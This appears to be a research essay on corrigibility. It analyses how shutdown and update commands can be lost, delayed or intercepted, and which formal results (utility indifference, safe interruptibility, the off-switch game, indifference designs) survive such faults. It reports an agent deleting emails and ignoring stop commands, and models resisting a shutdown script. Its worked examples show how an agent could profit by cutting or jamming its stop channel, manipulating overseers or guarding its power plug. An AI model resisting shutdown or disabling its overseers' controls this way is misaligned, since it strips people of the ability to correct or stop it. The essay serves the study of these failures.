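# Shutdown and update signals that can fail: which corrigibility results survive

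## The stop channel and the results that rely on it

A corrigible artificial agent tolerates, or better still assists, its programmers' attempts to switch it off or change its goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion, and researchers have since studied it mostly through small mathematical models in which a person can press a button and the agent can obey the button, disable it or influence the person who controls it. In most of these models, the agent registers the press and the consequences follow at once. Outside the models, a command to stop passes through phones, networks, software and motors, any of which can fail.

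A case from February 2026 shows the difference. Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, had given her email inbox over to OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks through other software. She had told it to confirm with her before acting, but it started deleting emails without asking. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, she sent repeated commands to stop and the agent carried on. PC Gamer quotes her as writing that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini. The summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Yue's explanation was that the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, when the software shortens a long record so that the model can still process it. That explains why the agent did not ask first, but not why the later commands to stop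 had no effect. Those commands could have failed in several places.

Such a command has to pass through four stages. The first is the press, in which the person does whatever counts as the command, and they have to be in a position to do it. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports on a paper by Oren Perez that found no usable stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 AI incidents, and traced the gap to law rather than engineering in four cases out of five. The second stage is transmission, in which the message travels from the phone to the machine. The third is reception, in which the agent, or the software around it, has to register the message and recognise it as an order to stop rather than a remark to deal with after the current task. The last is execution, in which the activity stops. An AI agent consists of a model and a "harness", the software that connects the model to files, accounts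 and tools. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that a convincing instruction to stop is worth little while the agent can still use those tools. An agent may also have started other processes, which keep running after the one that received the order has halted.

These four stages make up the *stop channel*, which is everything between a person's decision to stop the agent and the agent's stopping. The *update channel* is the same chain for a command that changes the agent's goal. Arbital's *Utility indifference* treats the two as one problem, since shutting down on command amounts to switching from a normal goal to the goal of coming safely to rest. They differ in practice, though, because anyone can see whether a machine has stopped, whereas an agent that has kept its old goal may behave for a long time just like one that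 has adopted the new one.

### What can go wrong with a command

A *lost stop* occurs when a person commands the agent to stop but the command has no effect and the agent carries on. The probability that a stop command fails in this way is λ. A television remote that misses one press in ten has λ = 0.1. A *false stop* occurs when the agent stops although the person wants it to continue, and φ is the probability of a stop under that condition. If a treadmill's safety clip slips off in one run out of fifty and halts the belt while the runner wants to keep going, φ = 0.02. The *delay* d is the number of time steps between a command and its effect. If a bus stops two minutes after a passenger rings the bell, d = 2 with one-minute steps. A long delay can do as much harm as a lost stop, because the emails keep disappearing until the command takes effect.

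A lost message causes a lost stop if the channel treats silence as "go on" (continue-by-default) and a false stop if it treats silence as "stop" (stop-by-default). A train that stops unless the driver keeps a handle pressed down is stop-by-default. An engineer can therefore trade λ against φ by changing the default, without making the channel more reliable.

*Interception* occurs when another person, another program or the agent itself blocks, alters or forges a command. From outside, a blocked command looks like a lost stop and a forged one looks like a false stop, but a fixed rate describes neither well because the interceptor can choose when to act. If a child hides the remote only during her favourite programme, it still works on most evenings, and λ measured over the year will look excellent.

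The channel may also work while the agent is wrong about it. The agent may believe the button is dead, or mistake a real command for a false alarm, as a driver might ignore a dashboard light that has often come on because of a loose connection. These mistakes matter in what follows because the formal results derive the agent's behaviour from what it expects. Its choices can depend more on the λ it believes in than on the λ an engineer would measure.

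### Why an ordinary goal is a reason to avoid a stop

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability the agent gives each outcome if it takes that action. The agents in these models pick the action with the highest expected utility, and saying that an agent "wants" something means only that it chooses this way. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does, or the probability of each action, in every situation it might face. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, it receives numbers called rewards at each step and looks for the policy that yields the most reward over time.

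This description doesn't mention survival, but the robot has to keep running to complete its task. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose that delivered coffee has a utility of 10 for a robot and undelivered coffee has none, and that the robot expects someone to press its stop button on the way with probability 0.2. If it leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it can disable the button, and doing so reduces its utility by 1, it gets 10 − 1 = 9, so it disables the button.

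Now let the channel be a bad one, with λ = 0.5, and let the robot know it. It then delivers the coffee whenever nobody presses and also in half the cases where somebody does, so that leaving the button alone yields (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) × 10 = 9, exactly as much as tampering. For any λ above 0.5 the robot leaves the button alone. It will look perfectly docile, and the reason is that the button hardly works. It has no reason to mend the button either, since a repair would only lower its expected utility. (The numbers are invented, and the sum comes from none of the papers discussed here.)

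The same problem arises when programmers try to change an agent's goal. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that maximises a utility function U and then learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one. The correction would lead to worse outcomes as measured by U, so the agent has an incentive to prevent it, however well it understands what the programmers intended.

Clark and Thorstad disagree about how far this argument reaches. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that the direction of the incentive follows from the goal itself. If a goal requires the agent to keep operating for some time, an earlier shutdown makes the agent achieve less of it, unless the agent believes the people who intervene are correcting a mistake. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for human welfare, and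 that nobody can predict how it will respond to shutdown without assumptions about the content and weight of all of them. Thorstad is right about prediction, and Clark concedes that forecasting behavior requires the magnitude of the incentive as well as its direction. But if a large class of goals creates the incentive, designers have enough reason to look for ways to remove it, even without a forecast.

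Experiments have not settled the matter, but one shows why the stages of the channel need to be distinguished. Thorstad describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that the next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models that they could shut themselves down by making the next request as usual, and the resistance vanished. At least some of what looked like a wish to continue may have been a failure of reception, in which the message arrived but the model did not work out what it was supposed to do.

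### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues list four informal properties of a corrigible agent. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least to report the damage to the programmers. It also preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

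They then narrow the problem to a single button. The programmers have a utility function for normal operation, U_N, which they regard as a first attempt and do not trust, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into one function U that satisfies five desiderata:

1. U must give the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the shutdown button.
2. U must not give it an incentive to prevent a press.
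3. U must not give it an incentive to press the button itself or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. U must give it an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent should maximise U_N.

The third demand matters because an agent that scores better switched off than running, and that cannot reach its own button, could deliberately do harm to frighten its programmers into pressing it. Soares and colleagues knew of no function that meets all five demands.

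None of the five desiderata corresponds to the repair of broken safety measures, the only one of the four marks that explicitly allows for a button that does not work. Later formulations omit repair too. In Elliott Thornley's version of the problem, as Thorstad presents it, the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should neither prevent nor cause a press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad replaces the button with a more general "shutdown request" and puts repair outside the scope of his paper. So a good part of this literature concerns an agent's attitude to a button that everyone assumes works.

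### Three promises

Utility indifference, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's that Soares and colleagues develop, adds a correction to the agent's utility so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the shutdown button. The agent therefore will not give up anything it values under its normal goal to make a press more or less likely, and it shuts down when it observes a press. However, Soares and colleagues show that it also will not give up anything it values to ensure that the systems it builds shut down.

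Safe interruptibility concerns agents that are still learning. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it in. The operator only wants to keep the robot dry, but the robot learns to stay indoors because trips outside often end without reward. In a worse case, a robot might learn to disable its shutdown button. Interruptions during training do not change the policy that a safely interruptible agent finally learns, which is the policy that would be best if it were never interrupted again. Orseau and Armstrong prove that some standard learning methods already have this property and that another acquires it with a small change.

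The off-switch game gives the agent a positive reason to leave its off switch in place. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a robot that aims at whatever is good for a certain person but is unsure what that is. It can carry out a plan it has in mind, switch itself off, or put the plan to the person and wait, which is called *deference*. If she judges her own interests correctly, she will allow a good plan and stop a bad one. The robot therefore does at least as well by waiting as by deciding alone, and strictly better if it thinks the plan could be good or bad for her. The argument depends on the quality of her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would not want a self-driving car to let an unaccompanied toddler switch it off, and they note that a robot would learn nothing from a switch-off that happened at random, like a lightning strike.

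A result about shutdown can concern what the agent wants, what it learns, or whether it stops. Utility indifference concerns what the agent wants. It does include a shutdown, but only for an agent that has observed the button press, so it assumes that the first three stages of the channel worked. Safe interruptibility concerns what the agent learns. The interruption overrides the agent's behaviour by force, and the theorems describe what the agent learns from being interrupted. The off-switch game also concerns what the agent wants, which in this case depends on its expecting the person to know better. Once the robot has chosen to wait, the rules of the game always carry out the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their result complementary to Orseau and Armstrong's, since theirs identifies when the best policy allows a switch-off and the other identifies when switch-offs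 leave learning undisturbed. Neither result covers an agent that doesn't object to stopping and whose learning is undisturbed, but which keeps running because the message never reached it.

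## Utility indifference when a press goes unobserved

An agent of that last kind cannot appear in the model that Soares and colleagues use to study utility indifference. In the model, the agent first takes an action, a_1. The programmers then either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent makes a single observation, o. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a_2, which may be to shut down. The utility U can depend on a_1, o and a_2, and the agent assigns a probability to each observation given each first action. The agent works out the best second action for every observation it might make, then chooses the first action with the highest expected utility given those later choices.

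The model represents a button press only through the agent's observation, o. Press is the set of observations indicating that someone has pressed the button. If the agent failed to notice a press, its observation would lie outside Press, which in the model is the same as no press.

### What the correction term does

The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to let U equal U_N when the agent observes no press and U_S when it observes one, where U_S awards a fixed number c for shutting down and less for carrying on. Soares and colleagues prove that if c is too low, the agent will sacrifice some of its task to prevent a press (Theorem 1), and that if c is too high, it will sacrifice some of its task to cause one (Theorem 2). In the coffee robot example, delivering coffee yields 10, the chance of a press is 0.2, and disabling the button lowers utility by 1. Leaving the button alone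 now yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × c, and disabling it yields 9, so the robot disables it whenever c is below 5. If the robot can press the button itself, it gets c for certain by doing so, which is better than leaving the button alone when c exceeds 10. Between 5 and 10 it does neither. That range narrows as the penalty for tampering shrinks, and with no penalty, only c = 10 removes both incentives.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* translates these theorems into casino bets to make the point that they are ordinary facts about expected value and have little to do with shutdown. A gambler who stands to win either $100 or $10 will accept a slightly smaller prize for better odds of winning the large one. The gambler is indifferent to the odds only if both prizes are the same.

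Programmers cannot simply fix c at the right number in advance, because the right number changes. An agent that starts out indifferent and then wins a lottery has more to lose from a shutdown than it had before. Soares and colleagues therefore replace the constant with a term that the agent computes for each first action:

f(a_1) = E[U_N | no Press; a_1] − E[U_S | Press; a_1]

Here E[U_N | no Press; a_1] is the expected value of U_N after a_1, averaged over only the cases where the agent observes no press. The full utility function U equals U_N when the observation is outside Press and U_S + f(a_1) when it is in Press. So f adds the value the agent would have expected from U_N if it observed no press, and subtracts the value it expects from U_S.

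Since f depends only on the agent's first action, it is constant by the time the agent chooses its second. Adding a constant to the value of every option doesn't change which one is best. An agent that observes a press therefore does whatever a pure U_S-agent would do, which is to shut down (Theorem 3).

The proof of Theorem 4 is one line of algebra. If the button is pressed, the agent's expected utility is E[U_S | Press; a_1] + f(a_1). When f is written out, the two U_S terms cancel, leaving E[U_N | no Press; a_1], which is also the agent's expected utility if the button is not pressed. The probability of a press therefore drops out, and the agent ranks its first actions by this quantity, which Soares and colleagues call v_N(a_1). By Theorem 5, the agent chooses its first action like a U_N-agent convinced that nobody will press the button, and if it then observes no press, it continues as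 a U_N-agent.

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent with a correction term of this family. The agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button that stands for a ban on petrol cars. After that it loses 2 for each petrol car and earns 1 for each electric one. It can give up one car in ten to lobby for a later press. Without the correction, it lobbied at every nonzero level of lobbying power Holtman tried. With the correction, it never lobbied, and the press came after the sixth time step, as it would have with no interference. But the corrected agent also behaved oddly, as Theorem 5 would suggest. Just before the press, which it could predict exactly, it stopped production to improve a petrol line that it would never use.

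### When the press does not arrive

Theorem 3 covers an agent that observes Press. If the signal is lost, the second half of Theorem 5 applies instead, and the agent continues its task. Pressing the button stops the agent with probability 1 − λ, and utility indifference does not increase this probability.

Other evidence of the press doesn't help either. If the agent sees a programmer hammering on a dead button, U is still U_N unless the designers included that observation in Press. The agent may understand what the programmer wants and still maximise U_N, because U depends on which observation the agent makes, not on what it infers from it. The designers could add hammering, shouting and angry emails to Press, but people angry about something else would then trigger false stops. Holtman's proofs have a similar gap, since they assume that the functions by which the agent reads its sensors,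 including the button, "do what they say they do".

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) use a model that separates the person's request, the agent's decision whether to obey, and the actual shutdown of the agent and any sub-agents. In their version of utility indifference, the switch between utility functions depends on the request itself, so an agent that has received no request has to weigh the chance that it missed one. They prove that under certain conditions, and with a large enough penalty k for carrying on after a request, the agent always shuts down when someone asks.

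If requests can get lost, meeting this guarantee can make the robot useless. The following calculation extends their model and does not appear in their paper. Suppose someone asks the coffee robot to stop with probability 0.2, and one request in ten gets lost. The robot then hears nothing either because nobody asked, with probability 0.8, or because the request was lost, with probability 0.02. If it carries on whenever it hears nothing, those cases contribute 0.8 × 10 − 0.02 × k. If it shuts down, they contribute 0, so it carries on only if k is below 400. The guarantee allows no request to go unanswered, so it requires a k above 400. With such a k the theorem still holds, but the robot shuts down whether or not it hears a request, so it never makes coffee.

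### Which worlds the agent averages over

The chance that a press will be lost also affects what the agent does before anyone presses. By Theorem 4, the agent ranks first actions by expected U_N over the cases in which it observes no press. If the channel loses presses, people did press in some of those cases. The following calculation, which is not in the paper by Soares and colleagues, adds the loss rate λ to their model and leaves U and f unchanged. It counts only presses lost before the agent's observation.

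Suppose that the world is one of two kinds, equally likely, and that the agent cannot yet tell which. If the agent carries on to the end, U_N assigns 10 to one world and 4 to the other. People always press in the world worth 10 and never in the world worth 4. Out of 200 cases, 100 are worth 4, and the agent observes no press in any of them. The other 100 are worth 10, and the agent observes no press in 100λ of them, because that many presses get lost. Its expected utility is the average over all the cases without an observed press:

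(100 × 4 + 100λ × 10) / (100 + 100λ) = (4 + 10λ) / (1 + λ)

With a perfect channel this is 4. With one press in ten lost it is 5/1.1, or about 4.55, and as λ approaches 1 it approaches 7. An agent that starts with a perfect channel will therefore accept any loss smaller than 3 in both worlds in order to cut the wire. Cutting the wire makes neither world better, but it lets the better one count. (At exactly λ = 1 the agent never observes a press, and f would need an average over cases that do not occur, so the value at 1 is best read as a limit.)

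If people instead press only in the world worth 4, the same steps give (10 + 4λ) / (1 + λ). This falls from 10 to 7 as λ rises from 0 to 1, so the agent will give up some utility to keep the channel working. If people press equally often in both worlds, lost presses add equal shares of both worlds to the cases where no press is observed. The average then stays at 7, and the agent has no reason to care about λ.

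| Loss rate λ | Presses only in the world worth 10 | Presses only in the world worth 4 | Presses equally often in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 4.55 | 9.45 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 1 (limit) | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The pattern does not depend on the numbers. Let each possible world have a value v and a probability q that people press in it, and write a bar for the average over worlds. The agent observes no press in a given world with probability 1 − (1 − λ)q, so its expected utility is

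V(λ) = [v̄ − (1 − λ) × avg(qv)] / [1 − (1 − λ) × q̄]

Differentiating with respect to λ gives a fraction whose denominator is the square of the one above. Its numerator is avg(qv) × [1 − (1 − λ)q̄] − q̄ × [v̄ − (1 − λ)avg(qv)]. The terms containing (1 − λ) cancel, leaving avg(qv) − q̄v̄, which is the covariance of q and v. If people tend to press in worlds where U_N is high, the covariance is positive and the agent gains from every additional lost press, whereas it loses if they tend to press in worlds where U_N is low.

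Whether the agent has an incentive to protect the channel or to break it depends on how good U_N is. People press the button when they dislike what is going on. If U_N is roughly right, they press mostly in worlds that also have low utility under U_N, so the agent has a reason to protect the channel. But the programmers installed the button because U_N might be wrong. A badly wrong U_N assigns high utility to outcomes that alarm people, and people will press the button in those worlds, so the agent has an incentive to break the channel in the situation the button is for.

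This is consistent with Theorem 4, which is about v_N, because breaking the channel raises v_N. Utility indifference guarantees only that the agent will not accept a lower v_N to change the probability of a press, and v_N is itself an average that depends on when presses reach the agent. Carey and Everitt observe that utility indifference need not give an agent any incentive to make sure it receives the right instruction. When the covariance is positive, the agent has an incentive to prevent that instruction from reaching it.

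Random false stops have no such effect. Holtman describes a stop-by-default button, for which an operations centre keeps sending signed messages that permit the agent to continue, and the agent treats their absence as a press. Suppose people withhold permission in the world worth 10 and grant it in the world worth 4, and a share φ of the messages is lost. The agent then observes no press in a share 1 − φ of the cases worth 4 and in none of the cases worth 10, so the average over cases with no observed press is 4 for any φ below 1. More generally, if messages are lost equally often in every world, the factor 1 − φ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the average and cancels. Lost messages therefore reduce working time without changing the agent's incentives, whereas a fault on a continue-by-default channel puts back into the average a case that the press would have removed.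 The agent may still gain from forging a permission on the stop-by-default channel.

### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues found that the average can mislead the agent even when every press arrives. In their example, the agent observes both the button and a coin toss, and U_N is worth 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. It can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the average over cases without a press is 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10, and the agent builds the arm. The coin is still fair, so the agent will be switched off half the time, and f will give it 10 each time as if the coin had landed heads.

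In the two-world case, using the arm to add presses in the bad world has the same effect on the average as cutting the wire to remove observed presses from the good one. Soares and colleagues also describe the reverse of their own example, in which an arm already presses the button on heads and the agent has an incentive to remove the arm. An agent that cannot reach its button could again do harm, but when things go badly. Arbital gives a related example for a different design, in which the agent treats the probability of a press as fixed at 25%. Such an agent would act as if it could buy a lottery ticket, promise to press the button if the ticket loses, and so win with a probability of 75%.

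Lost presses make the arm less attractive to the agent, as adding λ to the coin example shows. (This again extends the published example.) If a share λ of the arm's presses is lost, the cases without an observed press are all the heads and a share λ of the tails, so the arm is worth 10 / (1 + λ). With λ = 0.1 that is about 9.1, so the agent still builds the arm, and would even give up a little utility to make the button more reliable. The effect is much larger for long shots. Suppose that a gamble yields 10 with a probability of one in a thousand and otherwise nothing, and that the arm presses the button after every failure. With a perfect channel the agent values the gamble at 10. With one press in a hundred lost, it values the gamble at 0.001 × 10 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01), or about 0.91, because failures with a lost press are about ten times as common as wins. The agent still overrates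 the gamble, which is really worth 0.01, but the fault has removed most of the attraction. This doesn't justify installing a faulty button, because the same losses leave the agent running after one in every hundred real commands.

The phrase "managing the news" comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who used it in 1981 against evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. Building the arm makes the absence of a press excellent news about the coin but doesn't affect the coin. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might cure the problem, and Carey and Everitt describe a later proposal of this kind, Jessica Taylor's causal indifference. The agent asks how things would go if something outside the model set the request to "carry on", and how they would go if it set the request to "stop". A request set this way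 is no evidence about the world, so in the two-world case the answer to the first question is 7 regardless of λ and of when people press, and the arm becomes useless. However, Arbital's page records a suspicion that such an agent might misbehave because it ignores real correlations between the button and everything else.

Holtman's correction term avoids the averaging in another way. At the moment of the press, it compares what the agent could have earned from then on under its normal goal with what it can earn under the new one. In the two-world case, a press would bring compensation of 10 in the world worth 10 and 4 in the world worth 4. The expected total is therefore 7 whether or not the button is pressed, and whether or not a press is lost. However, the agent in Holtman's simulations knows the state of its world completely. An agent without that knowledge would have to rely on an estimate.

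Even causal indifference does not protect the first stage of the stop channel, where the person decides whether to ask for a shutdown. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which a person prefers a shutdown half the time. She asks for one exactly when she prefers it, unless the agent manipulates her, in which case she may not ask. Both utility-indifferent and causally indifferent agents manipulate her and then obey whatever she says. On average, this leaves her worse off than if the agent always shut down. Monitoring the channel would not reveal the problem, because no command is lost when she doesn't ask for a shutdown.

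### Any gain, at any cost to shutdown

Theorem 6 concerns the agent's ability to shut down after it has observed the press. The agent chooses between two first actions, one slightly better for the normal task and one that leaves it much better able to shut down. It chooses the one that is better for the normal task, however small that action's advantage under U_N and however large its disadvantage under U_S.

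Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a construction project. It could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the button, though this would take slightly more time or computing power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the project is worth 99.9 by U_N with the halting code, and a shutdown is worth 0 by U_S. Without the code, the project is worth 100 and a shutdown is worth −1,000, because the machines keep digging among the people on the site. If the agent writes the code, f is 99.9 − 0, so a press leaves it with 99.9. If it leaves the code out, f is 100 + 1,000, so a press leaves it with −1,000 + 1,100 = 100. Because the compensation f grows with the harm of a shutdown and always cancels it, the agent does better by leaving the code out, whether or not anyone presses the button.

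In *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a casino attendant asks a gambler to divide $100 between a red box and a blue box, and promises to adjust the blue box until it matches the red. A coin toss decides which box the gambler gets, so the gambler should put all the money in the red box. Arbital draws a warning from the same arithmetic, "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function", and applies it to an agent that can rewrite its own code. Deleting the shutdown routine would be disastrous if the button were pressed, but the agent expects to be fully compensated and so has no reason to keep the routine. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that, under a naive version of utility indifference, even a slight benefit from reusing the button's parts would be enough reason for the agent to dismantle it.

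A failure after the press arrives therefore affects the agent's choices differently from a failure before it arrives, even though the person at the button sees the stop fail in both cases. If the press never arrives, the agent's expected utility changes, for better or worse, with the covariance worked out above, but nothing changes for the agent if the press arrives and the excavators ignore it.

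Holtman objects that part of the result comes from how Soares and colleagues model the agent. They place its utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. When Holtman puts the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent or an accident could change it, the indifferent agent avoids changes that would make it behave differently, including changes to its goal after the press. But when offered new petrol cars in exchange for deleting its correction term, the agent refused four and accepted six, and afterwards lobbied to delay the press.

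Holtman's simulations confirm Theorem 6 on equipment. In one, a process will disable electric car production at the tenth step, and the agent can prevent this at the third step by giving up a single petrol car. Electric cars matter only after the press. An agent without a correction term gives up the car, but the indifferent agent does not, so after the press it builds electric cars for three steps and then stands idle. The indifferent agent also has no preference between a second assembly line that obeys a stop signal and an equally expensive one that cannot receive one. Adding a penalty for letting its prospects after a press fall too low changes both results in the simulation, but whether such incentives would keep a real channel in repair is a separate question.

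Soares and colleagues attribute the problem to a conflict between their fourth demand, on successors, and their fifth, on maximising U_N. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N-agent until the press cannot also devote resources to a shutdown that a U_N-agent would ignore. Programmers cannot solve this by telling it to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else, because it might then use up its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises the problem, showing that no single reward function can make an agent satisfy all five demands across a broad class of decision problems. Holtman claims all five for his design, but he proves his results for a restricted set of worlds, and for the fourth he assumes that an advanced agent will usually want to keep control of the sub-agents it builds. Armstrong's own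 version of indifference escapes Theorem 6, according to Soares and colleagues, but produces an agent that acts as if it held false beliefs and so takes bad gambles.

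## Indifference designs that depend on rare faults and correct beliefs

So far a lost or false signal has been a defect, but some older designs depend on such faults. Armstrong's report *Utility indifference* (2010) starts with a person holding a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest sign of defection. The AI could defeat this precaution by taking control of the explosives, the detonators or the person. Armstrong therefore put a quantum event between the finger and the explosion. The event almost always lets the explosives go off, but he adjusted the AI's utility so that only the rare failures affect its choices. In the discussion of *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a reader concluded that such an AI would act as if it were certain of the rare outcome. It would then have no reason to disarm the explosives.

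### A button that sometimes presses itself

*All the indifference designs*, Armstrong's catalogue of these methods, calls the version for a button a *causal counterfactual*. Suppose the button's circuit contains a random device. One time in a thousand it sends "press" whatever people do, one time in a thousand it sends "no press" whatever people do, and otherwise it passes on the person's choice. The agent's utility is U_S when the device forces "press", U_N when it forces "no press", and zero in all other cases.

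The agent gains nothing by persuading or threatening people, because their choice has an effect only in the 998 cases that don't affect its utility. It still obeys them. When it observes a press, either a person pressed, in which case nothing it does affects its utility, or the device did, in which case shutting down is best. It can't tell which, so it shuts down. The device gives the channel a λ and a φ of 0.001 each. If both were zero, none of the agent's actions would ever affect its utility.

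Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, illustrate the method with a robot at a concert. The robot is supposed to give wristbands at the door to visitors it judges to be adults, and later it serves drinks. Half the visitors are adults, and appearance correctly indicates whether a visitor is an adult two times in three. Staff check one visitor in a hundred, correct any mistake and fine the robot 1. The robot also loses 1 whenever it asks for ID. At the bar it earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without one. The robot would earn about 0.50 per visitor by judging honestly, but it gives everyone a wristband because that earns 0.99.

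The fix is to count drinks only for visitors whom the staff have checked, scoring 1 for serving an adult and −1 for serving a minor. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes to be adults. After it has given an adult-looking visitor a wristband and received no fine, it believes there is a 2/299 chance, or about 0.7%, that the visitor is an adult whom the staff have checked, and it serves the drink only because of that chance.

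For the general case, Armstrong and O'Rourke state conditions on the two rare events. Applied to the button, they are:

- Both events are *unriggable*, which means that no policy can change their probability.
- A forced press is never more probable than the lowest probability of a press that any policy could bring about, and the same holds for forced silence and the absence of a press. Each event thus guarantees its signal.
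- Each event is statistically independent of the reward attached to it.
- In every history, at least one of the two events still has a non-zero probability.

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that under these conditions the agent maximises the shutdown reward once a press is certain, and the normal reward once a press is ruled out.

### Faults the agent can detect, predict or cause

If the concert staff stamped the hand of everyone they checked, the robot would know that a visitor without a stamp did not count, and it would have no reason to refuse that visitor a drink. Similarly, if a fault log shows the agent that a person pressed the button and the device did not, both rare events have a probability of zero and every action is equally good to the agent.

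The agent may even seek out such a log. The following calculation, like the others on faulty devices in this section, extends the published definitions. Suppose a person presses with probability 0.2. The agent then observes a press in 0.998 × 0.2 + 0.001 = 0.2006 of all cases, and the device caused only 0.001 of that, or about one press in 200. If shutting down after one of these forced presses is worth 10, shutting down after an observed press is worth about 0.05. Suppose the designers also add an unrelated reward of 0.01 for staying switched on. Without the log, the agent still shuts down, since 0.05 is more than 0.01. With the log, it can shut down only when the device caused the press and stay on when a person did, which is worth about 0.06. The agent will therefore give up almost 0.01 in reward to get the log, and will then ignore every genuine press.

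Predictable faults distort the agent's plans even if nobody can influence them. Radio links fail in storms and networks fail under load, so faults often correlate with something that also affects the reward. Suppose the device forces silence three times as often in the poorer of the two equally likely worlds worth 10 and 4. The agent will then plan for normal operation as if the poorer world had a probability of 75%, which gives an expected value of (3 × 4 + 1 × 10) / 4 = 5.5 instead of 7.

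Faults are a worse problem when the agent can cause them. A one-in-a-thousand chance of forced silence is worth 0.01 to a coffee robot that values delivery at 10. If a jammed wire also counts as forced silence, the robot can raise this to 10 by jamming the wire. A commenter on *Utility indifference 2010 by FHI researcher* similarly worried that the AI might seize the detonator to make sure it never goes off. The designers therefore have to define the rare events by what happens inside the device, not by the effect on the signal, which the agent would have a reason to imitate.

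Even then, ordinary faults between the device and the agent can break the guarantee that a forced press arrives as a press. Suppose the wire loses one press in ten. If the device forces silence in 1,000 of a million cases and a press in another 1,000, then 100 of the forced presses are lost. An agent that hears nothing therefore counts 1,000 cases under U_N and 100 under U_S. If coffee is worth 10 and carrying on after a lost press reduces utility by k, the agent makes coffee only when k is below 100. This improves on plain utility indifference, under which the agent always carries on when it hears nothing. But the agent takes its odds from the device's forced cases rather than from how often people press. It treats one silence in eleven as a lost press, whereas the true figure is one in 41 if people press a fifth of the time.

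### Effective disbelief and default policies

Two related methods need no random device. An agent with *effective disbelief* acts as though some unriggable event Z could never happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke achieve this by giving the agent a constant reward c if Z occurs and its usual reward otherwise. They prove that it then behaves exactly like an agent that thinks Z is impossible. If Z is a coin landing heads, both agents will bet on tails at any odds, because the first gets c on heads whether or not it bets, and the second thinks heads can't happen.

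A designer might choose lost stops as Z, so that the agent makes no plans for them. The value of c doesn't matter as long as the agent cannot affect how often stops get lost. If it can, c gives it an incentive to change how often that happens. The coffee robot expects 0.8 × 10 from the cases where nobody presses, nothing from a press it obeys, and 0.2 × λ × c from lost presses. It therefore gains from breaking the channel if c is positive and from repairing it if c is negative.

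The *policy counterfactual* makes the reward depend on whether an event would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. At the concert, the default is to ask everyone for ID, which would give wristbands only to adults. The reward for a drink therefore depends on the visitor's age, and handing out more wristbands doesn't increase it. Asking everyone is a poor way to run the door, but the robot only has to work out what would happen if it did.

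The policy counterfactual is largely immune to a faulty channel because the actual signal matters only as evidence about how people were disposed at the start. Suppose the default for a robot with a stop button is to stand still. If nobody would have pressed the button on a robot that stood still, the robot keeps its normal goal, even when people are pressing because of what it is doing now. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that the policy counterfactual is not useful for giving people actual control, and offer the causal counterfactual for that purpose.

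### False beliefs and bad bets

The main objection to the causal counterfactual is that forcing a signal differs from people choosing it. Designers want the agent to compare a world where people press the button with one where they decide not to. *All the indifference designs* points out that in the rare event, people have instead tried to press it and failed, and they may behave very differently after that. According to *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, the agent ignores most of the actual probability and so forms strange beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions. The post considers telling people not to use bombs if the button fails to go down, but finds this brittle and unrealistic.

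The coffee robot shows what such beliefs can lead to. In a fifth of the cases of forced silence, someone has pressed the button without effect. If that person then pulls out the plug, the expected value of making coffee across these cases is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Locking the door to the socket prevents this but uses up 1 unit of value, leaving 9. The robot has to decide before it knows whether the device will act, so it leaves the button alone but locks the door every time.

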